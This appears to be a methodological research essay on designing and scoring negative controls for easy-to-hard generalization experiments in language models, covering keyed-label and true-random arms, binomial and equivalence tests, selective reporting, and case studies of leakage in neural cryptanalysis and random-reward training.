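Selectivity can also mislead. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity on two grammatical tasks, because the probes identified words more easily than sentence structure. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, omits control tasks on the grounds that memorizing words would not help its probes. That is a sound reason to skip a particular control, provided memorization cannot help.

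### Two tasks designed to be impossible

Researchers have also built tasks that language models should be unable to solve. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that trains a model on labels it produces itself. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no labels contradict one another. On several standard datasets, this worked about as well as training on correct answers, so the researchers suspected that labels had leaked and checked for it.

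Another experiment tested the method on a task designed to make it fail. A separate model wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as the better one. The instructions asked only which poem was better. Without labels, a model has no way to discover that mentioning the sun is what counts. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method did no better than random guessing.

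This control is reasonable for a method that uses no labels, but it is not closely matched to the real experiment. For instance, a leak in the mathematics dataset's files would not have affected the poems.

A preference for poems that mention the sun cannot serve as a control for easy-to-hard generalization, because the easy labels would reveal it. Suppose the easy pairs are short poems and the hard pairs are long ones. An unrelated yes/no rule matches the labels on 20 random pairs by chance about one time in a million, so 20 labeled easy pairs are enough to pick out "mentions the sun" from a very long list of candidate rules. The same rule then solves every hard pair. To repair the task, the experimenter could instead prefer the poem with the larger F<sub>k</sub>.

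Canavan and colleagues instead used questions with no correct answer. They mixed solutions to arithmetic word problems with political claims about what should be done. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the political claims. They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the arithmetic. If the two groups have the same average and the arithmetic scores have four times the variance, relative confidence is 80%. A value of 50% means that the method is as confident about politics as about arithmetic.

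Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. Good accuracy on answerable questions therefore doesn't imply that a method will show uncertainty on unanswerable ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, also reports that one method classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

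Canavan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in using this design as a negative control. Political claims look nothing like arithmetic, and some methods learned to tell the two datasets apart, so their low scores partly reflect the difference in text. Keyed labels avoid this problem because the question text is the same in both runs. They also give every question a definite label, so the experimenter can measure accuracy as well as confidence.

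### A protocol with four arms

No published easy-to-hard study appears to have run a keyed-label arm, although a small control could easily go unnoticed in an appendix. The closest precedent is a probe experiment in *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text. The experiment assigns each multiple-choice question a fixed random answer from A to D, then repeats the whole probe-training procedure. Accuracy was more than 25 points higher on the real answers than on the random ones at the place where the model forms its answer, and less than 10 points higher at a place the researchers had suspected carried no answer. The experiment has no easy and hard sets, but its relabeling is almost what an easy-to-hard control needs.

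The following example uses 1,000 easy science questions from grades 3 to 5 for training and 1,500 hard ones from grade 8 for testing. Every question has four options, and each letter is the correct answer about equally often.

| Arm | Training and test labels | Expected accuracy on hard questions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | The original answers | Unknown | The main result |
| Keyed labels | A PRF | 25% | Detects faults shared with the real run |
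| True-random labels | A physical source of randomness | 25% | Does the same without a hardness assumption |
| Planted leak | A PRF with a second key, with 150 hard questions and their labels in place of 150 easy ones | Up to 32.5% | Shows whether the control can detect a leak |

The 32.5% figure assumes the model memorizes all 150 leaked answers and guesses on the other 1,350. The experiment then runs in this order.

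1. **State the aim.** Write down which faults the controls should detect and what result will count as an alarm. Bots and colleagues advise defining a null result in advance. Eggers and colleagues recommend preregistration because researchers have a motive to adjust placebo tests of their own work until they pass.
2. **Fix the questions.** Settle the text, difficulty ratings and split, and number the groups of reworded copies. A question without copies is a group of one.
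3. **Fix the procedure.** Write a single script that takes a dataset with labels and carries out preparation, tuning, training, checkpoint choice and grading. Nobody should edit it between arms.
4. **Fix the model.** Save the pretrained weights that all four arms will start from.
5. **Draw the keys.** Only now generate two random 256-bit keys, on a machine that the model and its tools cannot reach. Nothing in the first four steps can depend on a key that did not exist. Fill the true-random table at the same time. Most operating systems pass physical noise through a cryptographic generator, which would bring back the hardness assumption, so this arm needs the output of a hardware source or actual dice.
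6. **Make the labels.** Read F<sub>k</sub>(group number) as a fraction between 0 and 1. If 24% of the original answers are A and 26% are B, fractions below 0.24 become A, those from 0.24 to 0.50 become B, and so on. For the true-random arm, draw a fraction for each group from the physical source.
7. **Replace the answers.** Put the new labels exactly where the original ones were in the raw dataset, including the hard labels. Leave the keys on the other machine.
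8. **Run the arms.** Use the same random seeds for all four, and give the datasets neutral names so that whoever supervises the runs does not know which control is which. The real arm will probably reveal itself by its accuracy.
9. **Grade the results.** Apply the same grader to every arm, then grade the keyed-label and true-random models a second time against the original answers.
10. **Report every run.** List all the keys, including those from abandoned runs, so that nobody can keep drawing keys until the control looks clean. Publish the keys at the end and do not use them again.

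The seventh step treats the hard labels and the key differently because only the labels exist in the real experiment. If the real run leaves its hard labels in a readable folder, the control must do so too, or it won't reveal the fault. A model that found the key, however, could label every hard question correctly in a way that is impossible in the real run.

The planted leak has a precedent in epidemiology. Bots and colleagues describe synthetic positive controls, in which researchers take an outcome that the treatment does not affect, alter the data (for example, by doubling the outcome's frequency), and check whether the analysis finds the added effect. If the planted-leak arm stays at 25%, a clean result in the keyed-label arm is little evidence that there is no leak, because this model and training procedure would not have picked up a leak of that size.

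The planted-leak arm also guards against faults that lower scores, which Bots and colleagues say negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting. With a badly chosen learning rate, a model might learn nothing in any arm. The keyed-label arm would then show no generalization, as expected, and only the planted-leak arm would reveal the fault. A copied question tests only one route to an inflated score, so the experimenter can test others by sorting a file by answer or loosening the grader, one fault at a time.

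Running the keyed-label arm several times, with a fresh key each time, is also worthwhile because it can reveal error bars that are too narrow. Eggers and colleagues describe a similar check by Fowler and Hall, who were testing a claim that shark attacks had cost Woodrow Wilson votes in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916. Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis for 593 combinations of state and election year without any shark attacks and found a "significant" effect in 27% of them, when 5% would be expected by chance.

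A failed control does not show how large the bias is in the real run. *Negative controls* warns that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main result, or the reverse. Suppose 10% of the hard questions leak and the model memorizes them. In the keyed-label arm, accuracy rises 7.5 points, from 25% to 32.5%. If the model would have answered 80% of the real questions correctly without the leak, the same leak raises its real score by only 2 points, to 82%. Subtracting 7.5 points from the real score would overcorrect, so the experimenter should find the fault, remove it and run all the arms again.

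## Scoring the control and deciding what counts as failure

Even a sound control run will rarely score exactly at chance. If a model gets 51.8% of the hard questions right where guessing would get 50%, the experimenter needs a rule for telling luck from a fault. The rule also needs to cover scores closer to chance, because a small test can produce one despite a serious fault.

### Why gap-recovered ratios fail

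SGR and PGR, the gap-recovered ratios used for the real experiment, are unsuitable for scoring the control. The trained and untrained models all score near chance on it, so the ratio divides noise by noise. If the untrained model scores 50.0%, the hard-trained model 50.4% and the easy-trained model 50.9%, SGR is 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 225%. On 1,000 two-choice questions, each score has a standard error of 1.6 points, so these differences are all within noise. If the hard-trained model had answered five fewer questions correctly, SGR would have been −900%.

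Noise can also produce believable ratios. If the three scores are equally likely to come out in any order, SGR is equally likely to be negative, between 0% and 100%, or above 100%, and its median is 50%. With independent, normally distributed noise, about 43% of runs would have an SGR of at least 70%, the lower end of the range that Hase and colleagues reported for real data. Averaging SGR over more runs doesn't help, because a denominator close to zero occasionally produces a value large enough to dominate the average.

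Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, faced the same problem when comparing trading strategies' scores on the data used to select them with their scores on new data. Setting a minimum of 0.5 for the denominator kept the ratio finite, but the ratio's size then depended on that minimum, so Nikolopoulos relied mainly on the plain difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, reports a ratio only if the denominator's confidence interval excludes zero. That rule would suppress about 95% of the ratios from sound controls, and it is also sensible for the real experiment.

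Accuracy above chance avoids the problem. For an accuracy *a* and a chance level *c*, it is simply a − c. To compare tasks with different numbers of answer options, Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses

(a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

The denominator is now a constant. The result is the share of questions the model knows, assuming it guesses on the rest. Scores of 55% on two-choice questions and 32.5% on four-choice questions both give 10%, the share of hard questions leaked in the planted-leak arm.

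### The binomial test

If nothing has leaked, the number of correct answers on a two-choice control follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in fair coin tosses, even if the model gives the same answer to every question. The exact binomial test computes the probability of getting at least *k* out of *n* right by luck:

p = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2<sup>n</sup>

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*. With 1,000 questions, the normal approximation puts the one-sided 5% cutoff at about 52.6%. The exact test gives p = 5.3% for 526 correct answers and 4.7% for 527, so the control should be flagged at 527 or more.

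The next table gives the exact cutoff for several test sizes. Its last column shows how high the model's true accuracy must be for the test to raise an alarm 80% of the time (80% power).

| Two-choice questions | Correct answers needed for an alarm | True accuracy detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 139 (55.6%) | 58.0% |
| 500 | 269 (53.8%) | 55.6% |
| 1,000 | 527 (52.7%) | 54.0% |
| 4,000 | 2,053 (51.3%) | 52.0% |
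| 10,000 | 5,083 (50.8%) | 51.2% |

Detecting a true accuracy of 52% with 80% power takes about 3,900 questions. A test with 1,000 questions would miss it two times out of three.

With four options, the chance level is 25%, and 1,500 questions give a cutoff of 404 correct answers, or 26.9%. That test has 80% power to detect a leak of about 57 questions. Open-ended answers make a control far more sensitive. If each label is a random number from 0 to 9,999, a model that guesses on 1,000 questions has about a 0.5% chance of getting two or more right. Two correct answers are therefore good evidence of a fault.

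### When the simple cutoff is wrong

These cutoffs assume evenly split labels, unrelated questions and a single model chosen without looking at its hard-test score. Violating any of these assumptions can cause false alarms.

**Uneven labels.** Always giving the more common answer scores 53.9% on StrategyQA, the yes/no trivia set used by Hase and colleagues. If a control kept those proportions, testing this strategy against 50% on the full set of 2,290 questions would give a p-value of about 1 in 10,000. The right baseline depends on how often the model gives each answer. If 60% of the labels are "yes" and the model says "yes" 90% of the time, its expected score by chance is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%.

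Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each label, so always giving the same answer scores 50% on any yes/no task. Jiang reported balanced accuracy for a task about counting brackets in Python code, where only 7 of the 16 possible labels occurred. On that task, it differed from ordinary accuracy by up to 55 percentage points.

Because reworded copies of a question share a label, one lucky guess can count several times. Suppose 1,000 questions consist of 250 groups of four copies, and the model answers all four alike. There are then only 250 independent guesses, and a cutoff of 527 correct answers gives a false alarm about 21% of the time instead of 5%. The experimenter should count groups instead of questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does this, and in one of its experiments 134 test prompts form 52 groups.

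**Choosing the best checkpoint.** On 500 two-choice questions, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The best of 20 independent guessers will typically score about 54%, which is 1.87 standard errors above the average, and at least one of the 20 will reach the single-model cutoff 63% of the time.

Nikolopoulos simulated the effect of selecting the best of many worthless trading strategies. A strategy picked at random looked statistically significant 5.3% of the time. The best of 10 did so 40.2% of the time, and the best of 100 almost always, but the winners did no better than chance on new data. Choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and testing it on another removes this inflation in easy-to-hard experiments too.

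Checkpoints from one training run give similar answers, so their scores vary less than independent guessers' scores. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8, the best of 20 will average about 52%, compared with 54% for independent guessers. Nikolopoulos estimates the effective number of candidates by squaring the actual number and dividing by the sum of all the squared correlations. In a simulation, 500 strategies that were copies of 10 behaved like about 10 independent ones. But the estimate is least accurate when all the candidates form one cluster, as checkpoints from a single run do.

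A relabeling test handles all of these complications without an estimate of the correlations.

1. Save every checkpoint's answers to the hard questions.
2. Draw new random labels in the same way as the original control labels, with the same proportions and one label for each group of copies.
3. Score the saved answers against the new labels and record the best checkpoint's accuracy.
4. Repeat the last two steps 9,999 times and count the *b* draws that equal or exceed the actual control score.
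5. Compute p = (b + 1) ÷ 10,000.

The added 1 counts the actual labels as one of the draws, so p is never zero. Jiang applies the same correction to a different test. The procedure works because a model with no information about the hard labels should do as well on new labels as on the actual ones.

This test checks whether anything besides the checkpoint choice raised the score. If the experimenter also chose the real experiment's checkpoint by hard-test accuracy, that choice is a fault the control should reveal. The experimenter should therefore also compare the chosen checkpoint's score with the ordinary cutoff.

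### Keys and training seeds

Repeating a control with a new key is more informative than repeating it with a new training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. A new key produces a new set of coin tosses, so four runs with different keys on 1,000 questions give 4,000 independent tosses. A new seed leaves the labels unchanged, so if a model prefers to answer "yes" and the key happens to produce 52% "yes" labels, that imbalance will raise the model's score with every seed.

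When the real experiment uses five seeds, as in Hase and colleagues' work, the control should pair each seed with a fresh key. The average of five scores on 1,000 questions then has a standard error of 0.7 points. If the runs shared a key and their scores had a correlation of 0.6, it would be 1.3 points.

The average can also hide a fault that affects only some runs. Jiang trained a small network four times on a parity task, then tested how well a probe could read the answer from the first layer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one run scored 1.0 and the other three scored between 0.21 and 0.25, so the average of 0.43 didn't represent any of the runs. Similarly, a model might find a readable answer file in only one run out of ten.

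The experimenter should test each run as well as the average, with a stricter cutoff for the individual runs. Ten separate tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each run at 0.5% keeps the overall chance near 5%, and it raises the cutoff for 1,000 questions from 527 correct answers to 542.

### Why a nonsignificant result isn't enough

A control can stay below the alarm cutoff even when the experiment is flawed. With 100 two-choice questions, a fault that raises the true accuracy to 55% would go undetected about three times out of four. Smaller tests miss such faults more often, so an experimenter could get a clean control by using fewer questions.

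Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, demonstrate this with data on young people abducted by a rebel army in Uganda. The abducted group was older than the comparison group. As Hartman and Hidalgo randomly discarded more of the comparison group, the difference in age stayed the same on average, but the usual significance test failed to detect it more often.

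They recommend an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the bias is large and requires evidence that it is small. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest bias that would not matter. Two one-sided tests then check that the bias is below the upper limit and above the lower one. The bias passes both tests at the 5% level exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

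The choice of test can change the result. Hartman and Hidalgo reexamined one background variable in each of ten published natural experiments. Nine passed the usual test, but only five, including one borderline case, passed an equivalence test.

The margin should depend on the size of the effect on the real task. Hartman and Hidalgo suggest using the main effect itself, or 0.36 standard deviations when no such benchmark is available. Both margins are too wide here. A bias as large as the main effect could explain the whole result, and 0.36 standard deviations is almost 16 percentage points on four-choice questions. If an experimenter expects easy training to add 8 points on the real task and will accept a bias of at most a quarter of that, the margin is 2 points.

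The earlier control with 1,500 four-choice questions passes if the 90% interval around its score lies between 23% and 27%. A single run gives an interval of about ±1.8 points, so it can pass only if its score is within 0.2 points of 25%. A sound control would do that about one time in nine. Three runs with fresh keys give 4,500 answers and an interval of about ±1.1 points, and a sound control would then pass about 85% of the time. For example, if 1,148 of those answers were correct, or 25.5%, the interval would run from 24.4% to 26.6% and the control would pass.

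These intervals assume that the runs' scores differ only because of chance in the labels, which gives them a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If the scores vary more than that, the experimenter should calculate the interval from the spread between runs, and will probably need more runs.

Some designs cannot pass because their confidence interval is too wide for the margin. With 1,000 two-choice questions, the interval is ±2.6 points, so even a score of exactly 50% would fail if the margin were 2 points. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that researchers can calculate whether a threshold is reachable before collecting any data.

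Readers may disagree about the margin, so Hartman and Hidalgo also recommend reporting the smallest margin that the result would have passed. In the example with 4,500 answers, that margin is about 1.6 points. A reader who insists on a margin of 1 point can see that the control was not precise enough for that.

The binomial and equivalence tests answer different questions, and together they allow four outcomes.

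| Is the score significantly above chance? | Does it pass the equivalence test? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The control is clean to within the margin |
| No | No | The result is inconclusive, and the control needs more questions or keys |
| Yes | Yes | There is probably a fault, but its effect on the control is small |
| Yes | No | There is probably a fault, and its effect may be large |

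When the answer to both tests is "yes", the experimenter should still look for the cause. In observational research, a placebo test with a very large sample will often reveal a trivial bias, because few things in society are completely unrelated. The expected score on a true-random control, however, is exactly chance unless something is wrong, so even a small excess needs an explanation if it recurs with new labels.

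### Comparing the real effect with the control effect

A significant effect in the main experiment and a nonsignificant one in the control don't establish that the main effect is genuine, though researchers often conclude that they do. The difference between the two effects may not be significant.

Suppose training on easy questions changes a model's answers to 100 of 1,000 hard questions from wrong to right, and its answers to 60 others from right to wrong. The gain is 4.0 points with a standard error of 1.3, which is clearly significant. The control model scores 52.0%, 2.0 points above chance with a standard error of 1.6, which is not significant. But the real gain exceeds the control effect by only 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 6.0. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with a bias that explains the entire gain.

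The experimenter should therefore report the difference between the effects with its own interval. Both arms were small, so this interval would barely have excluded zero even if the control had scored exactly 50.0%. Running the control with ten keys would have narrowed the interval to 1.3–6.7 points.

The two effects should also use the same baseline. A lenient grader raises the scores of trained and untrained models alike, so it may have little influence on the real gain. But a control effect measured from the chance level includes the grader's whole contribution. Subtracting the untrained model's control score makes the comparison fairer, although it adds noise. The known chance level is still the better baseline for detecting a fault.

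Comparing models question by question reduces noise in the real arm because it removes differences in question difficulty. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, for example, two training datasets differed by 0.50 standard deviations when compared prompt by prompt, but by only 0.08 when treated as separate samples. This pairing is less useful between the real and control arms because their labels are unrelated.

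Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, argue that a placebo effect should not differ significantly from zero and should differ significantly from the main effect. An equivalence test strengthens the first standard by preventing a control from passing just because its estimate is imprecise.

### Selective reporting

Researchers want their own placebo tests to pass, and Dreber and colleagues looked for signs that this affects what gets published. They collected placebo tests from 377 papers published in 11 leading economics journals between 2009 and 2021. If every tested effect were zero and researchers reported every test, 5% of the tests would be significant at the 5% level. In the average paper, only 3.1% were significant.

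The shortfall was clearest for the most damaging results, significant placebo effects in the same direction as the main result. These appeared in 1.29% of tests, about half the expected 2.5%. At least 98.9% of the papers concluded that their placebo tests supported their research design. These figures probably understate selective reporting, because some of the tested effects were presumably not zero. Dreber and colleagues could not tell whether researchers left out the bad results or journals rejected the papers containing them.

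Researchers can preregister a study by publishing their analysis plan before they see the data. This is hard to enforce in observational economics, where the data often exist already and nobody can verify that the researchers haven't looked. A keyed-label control avoids this difficulty if the experimenter publishes the plan before drawing the key, because the labels do not exist until then.

The plan should specify the number of keys and seeds, the alarm cutoff, the equivalence margin, and how many extra runs an inconclusive result allows. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, also advises setting the margin in advance and basing it on the smallest effect that would matter. An experimenter who chose the margin after seeing a control score of 53% could decide that 4 points was negligible.

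Before training the relevant models, Jiang wrote down pass/fail rules for six tests of how far the findings extended. Five of the predictions failed, and the sixth held in new runs of the original setting but not in a deeper network. One rule was also unusable because the planned statistic had the same value in every condition. Running the scoring script on simulated answers before drawing a key would help an experimenter catch that kind of mistake.

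Nikolopoulos warns that researchers can also tune a method until it passes a known control. An experimenter who changes the code after failing the control should draw a new key for the next test, because the old labels have already influenced the code.

Complete reporting would also let readers check the field as a whole. At the 5% level, about 5 of every 100 sound controls should raise a false alarm. The probability that 100 independent controls would produce none is 0.6%, so finding no false alarms among that many published controls would be evidence of selective reporting.

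## Reading success on the control: leaked information and faulty grading

Many faults can push a control's score above the alarm cutoff, and the score alone doesn't identify which one did. Suppose a model answers 30% of 1,500 four-option hard questions correctly in the keyed-label arm, where guessing would get 25%. Someone may have left 100 of the answers in a file the model could read, the grader may be too lenient, or the key may be easy to guess. A few well-chosen reruns narrow the search, whereas reading the code for bugs is slow and the first bug found may not be the one that raised the score.

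### The diagnostic sequence

The experimenter first repeats the whole run with a new key and new questions, to rule out luck and faults specific to the old ones. If the score is still above chance, the experimenter runs it again with truly random labels, changing nothing else. No algorithm can predict these labels for new questions, so success on them must come from leakage or faulty grading. If the score falls to chance instead, the model was probably exploiting the key or a weakness in the function.

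| Step | What to change | If the score returns to chance | If it stays above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw a new key and use new questions | The cause was luck, or a fault tied to the old key, labels or questions | Go to step 2 |
| 2 | Use true-random labels | The key was exposed or guessable, or the function is weak. Go to step 4 | The fault is leakage or grading. Go to step 3 |
| 3 | Keep the model's saved answers from step 2, redraw the labels and grade again | The fault is leakage | The fault is in the grading |
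| 4 | Return to keyed labels, with a new key created and stored on an isolated machine | The earlier keys were exposed or guessable | Go to step 5 |
| 5 | Use a different function, again with an isolated key | The first function, or the code for it, is weak | The keyed and true-random arms probably differ in some other way |

The third step is to regrade the same responses against newly drawn random labels, which requires no training. Suppose the grader accepts any response that contains the right letter, and the model names two letters in a fifth of its responses. The grader marks half of those correct and a quarter of the others, which makes 30% in total. A leak of 100 of the 1,500 answers also produces 30%, because the model gets those 100 right and a quarter of the remaining 1,400. Against the new labels, the responses would still score about 30% if the grader was at fault, but about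 25% if answers had leaked, because the leaked answers match only the original labels.

If the score returns to chance in the first step, the original run may still have been faulty. The old questions may have contained duplicates that the new ones lack, or the old labels may have been in a log file. The experimenter can find out which by changing one thing at a time, first running the old questions with a new key and then new questions with the old key.

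A quick test can also show whether a model has the key or only some of the labels. After training, the experimenter writes new questions, labels them with the same key and tests the model on them. A model that has only seen leaked labels must guess on these questions, while one that can compute the function will do as well on them as on the original ones.

A key can be guessable even if nobody has seen it. If a program derives the key from the clock, in whole seconds, an attacker who knows the year has about 32 million possibilities to try, fewer than for a 25-bit key. A program may also fail to load the key and use an empty string instead, without giving an error. Drawing a new key doesn't help, since the program will fail to load that one too. The experimenter can catch this failure by using separate code to recompute a few labels from the recorded key.

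### Where the sequence can mislead

If a fault raises the true accuracy to 28%, a single run on 1,500 questions will miss the alarm cutoff by chance about 17% of the time. An experimenter who ran the true-random arm only once would then suspect the key when the fault was actually a leak. With four runs on fresh random tables, the chance that all four miss the cutoff is less than one in a thousand, provided that the fault affects every run equally.

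Intermittent faults are harder to trace. If a model finds a readable answer file in one run out of ten, the experimenter needs 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen again. Searching the logs of the successful run is usually quicker, especially if the model can use tools and the logs record which files it opened.

The second step also assumes that both arms handle their labels identically. If the model can read the folder containing the keyed labels, but the true-random labels are on another machine, the score will return to chance in the true-random arm, and a reader of the table will wrongly suspect the key or the function. Such a difference in handling is also the most likely explanation when a model scores above chance on two unrelated functions with isolated keys but not on true-random labels. The experimenter should pass both sets of labels through the same script and store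 them in the same place before considering a real cryptographic break.

Several faults can be present at once. If the keyed-label arm scores 34% and the true-random arm 30%, and the difference is too large to be luck, the experimenter should look for a leak or grading fault and also for a problem with the key.

### Repeated ciphertexts

Dani, Nakka and Saxena (2024), in *Breaking Indistinguishability with Transfer Learning*, reported that a neural network could distinguish messages encrypted with SPECK32/64, a cipher that the US National Security Agency designed for small devices. They encrypted two fixed messages millions of times with the same key, combining the message with a random number before each encryption. Given a 32-bit ciphertext, the network correctly identified which message it contained about 99% of the time.

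If the random numbers are uniform 32-bit values and the network doesn't see them, no learner should be able to do this. Each message then produces every possible ciphertext equally often, so even someone with the key could only guess. The experiment should therefore have behaved like a true-random control, and a score of 99% indicates a fault.

The reported results suggest that the network had memorized repeated ciphertexts. Extra rounds of encryption should make a real weakness harder to exploit, but accuracy was 99.4% with 5 rounds and 99.2% with the full 22.

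The way accuracy grew with the amount of data is even more telling. In a second experiment, Dani and colleagues changed the key and trained a small classifier on features from the first network. Suppose each message had only N different ciphertexts, and that the classifier recognized every ciphertext it had seen in training and guessed on the rest. With *n* training examples per message, its expected accuracy would be

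1 − ½e<sup>−n/N</sup>

The next table compares this formula with the results for the full cipher. It uses N = 65,536, the number of values a 16-bit number can take.

| Training examples per message | Accuracy expected from memorization | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 53.7% | 53.6% |
| 10,000 | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| 100,000 | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 200,000 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| 290,000 | 99.4% | 99.4% |

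The match is so close that the random numbers almost certainly took only 65,536 values and the same ciphertexts appeared in both the training and test data. Removing the test ciphertexts that also occur in the training data and measuring accuracy on the rest would test this directly.

A new key alone would not have exposed this fault, because accuracy returned to 99% after enough training on the new key's ciphertexts. The result of a true-random run would have depended on how the experimenter assigned the labels. If the experimenter had tossed a coin for each row of the dataset, two copies of a ciphertext would have had unrelated labels, and memorization would no longer have helped. Copies would have shared a label if the experimenter had instead tossed one coin for each distinct ciphertext, and the score would have stayed high, suggesting a leak.

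### An attack that others could not reproduce

In 2012, M. M. Alani reported that neural networks could decrypt DES, a US encryption standard from the 1970s, and its stronger successor Triple DES. The networks learned from pairs of messages and ciphertexts, about 2,000 for DES and 4,000 for Triple DES. Training on a single computer took 51 minutes for DES and 72 minutes for Triple DES. The original version of the linear attack, a well-known conventional method of breaking DES, needed 2<sup>47</sup> known messages, about 69 billion times as many as the DES network.

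Xiao, Hao and Yao (2019), in *Neural Cryptanalysis*, could not reproduce these results and argued that Alani's networks had too few parameters to approximate the full ciphers. DES scrambles each message in 16 rounds. The best of their own three networks predicted ciphertexts almost perfectly after one round and better than chance after two. After three rounds, its accuracy stayed at 50%, even with about a million training pairs.

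Alani's data may have contained repeats, or the grading may have been faulty, but the failed reproduction and the published scores aren't enough to tell what went wrong. Conventional methods easily break three rounds, so the 50% score on three rounds isn't evidence that they are secure. Xiao and colleagues suspected that their networks were too simple.

Xiao and colleagues tested three networks on a single round of DES, which scrambles only half of the message and moves the other half around unchanged. A network that learns where the unchanged bits go and guesses the rest will score 75%. Two of the three networks, including one with Alani's design, scored exactly that. Xiao and colleagues had set the baseline at 75%, so they counted both as failures. With the usual baseline of 50%, both would have looked like successful attacks.

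### Checks that rule out particular leaks

When Wen and colleagues suspected that the real labels had leaked into their self-labeling method, they made three checks:

- They repeated the experiment several times on different datasets.
- They copied the dataset into a new file without any labels and ran the method on that file.
- One of the researchers replicated the findings independently, with different code and a different model.

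The second check is the most decisive because a program can't read labels that aren't in its input. This check would also have exposed a leak that affected every dataset in the same way, which the first check could have missed. The independent replication guards against bugs in the original code, such as a function that passes labels by mistake. None of the three checks rules out that the model memorized public benchmark answers during pretraining, because those answers are in its weights and not in the experiment's files.

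The model needs the easy examples' labels for training, but the experimenter can delete the labels for the hard examples from the training machine, save the trained model's answers, and grade them elsewhere. If the control's score then drops to chance, the model or the training code had access to the deleted labels in the original run.

### Which leaks to look for first

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much different kinds of leakage inflate scores on 2,047 public datasets with yes/no labels. Roth ran a correct procedure and a leaky one on each dataset, using the same split into training and test data, and measured the difference in AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

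Textbooks often warn against preparing training and test data together, such as by rescaling the whole dataset before splitting it. Doing so inflated AUC by no more than 0.005 in any of the nine conditions Roth reports. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores added 0.040 on average and raised the score in 92% of datasets. Choosing the best of ten random seeds added 0.045, and using test data to decide when to stop training added 0.008.

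In a second experiment on seeds, choosing the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed. The figure for configurations includes some real improvement, because the best configuration was compared with one picked at random, and some configurations are better than others. On a control with random labels, no configuration is better than another, so any gain from choosing the best is spurious.

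Duplicates had a larger effect on models that memorize better. With 10% duplication, the average inflation ranged from 0.37 standard deviations for a simple probabilistic classifier to 1.11 for unrestricted decision trees. Large language models can memorize a great deal, so it is worth checking for duplicates early. However, all of these datasets were tables of numbers and categories, so the results may not carry over to text.

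Roth also included a placebo run, in which both procedures were correct and differed only in their random seeds. Random forests' scores typically varied by 0.003 between seeds, and in 10% of cases a new seed changed which of two algorithms looked better. Roth treated effects below about 0.003 as possible noise.

When Roth combined four leaks, the total inflation was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 92% of datasets. So if an experimenter fixes one leak and the control's score barely changes, the leak may still have been a real fault, with another fault keeping the score high.

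### The dispute over random rewards

Researchers sometimes agree that a model succeeded on a control but disagree about why. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program normally checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues replaced this check with random rewards, which carried no information about which answers were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders in reinforcement learning, reports that Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little or got worse.

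Shao and colleagues graded the test against the original answers, and the model may have known many of those answers, or how to work them out, before this training began. So the result doesn't mean that the model learned something that is impossible to learn from random rewards.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized problems from MATH-500. They gave models only the first 60% of each problem. The Qwen model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2% correctly.

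Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems, such as chains of five or ten operations on random numbers. They trained Qwen on 700 problems of each length and tested it on another 300. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The comparison with MATH-500 is imperfect because the new problems are also a different kind of task, and the correct rewards gave partial credit for close answers.

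They also found that untrained Qwen models scored much worse when the prompt used the official chat format than when it didn't. Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from closing this gap, so comparing against the chat-format score exaggerated what training had achieved.

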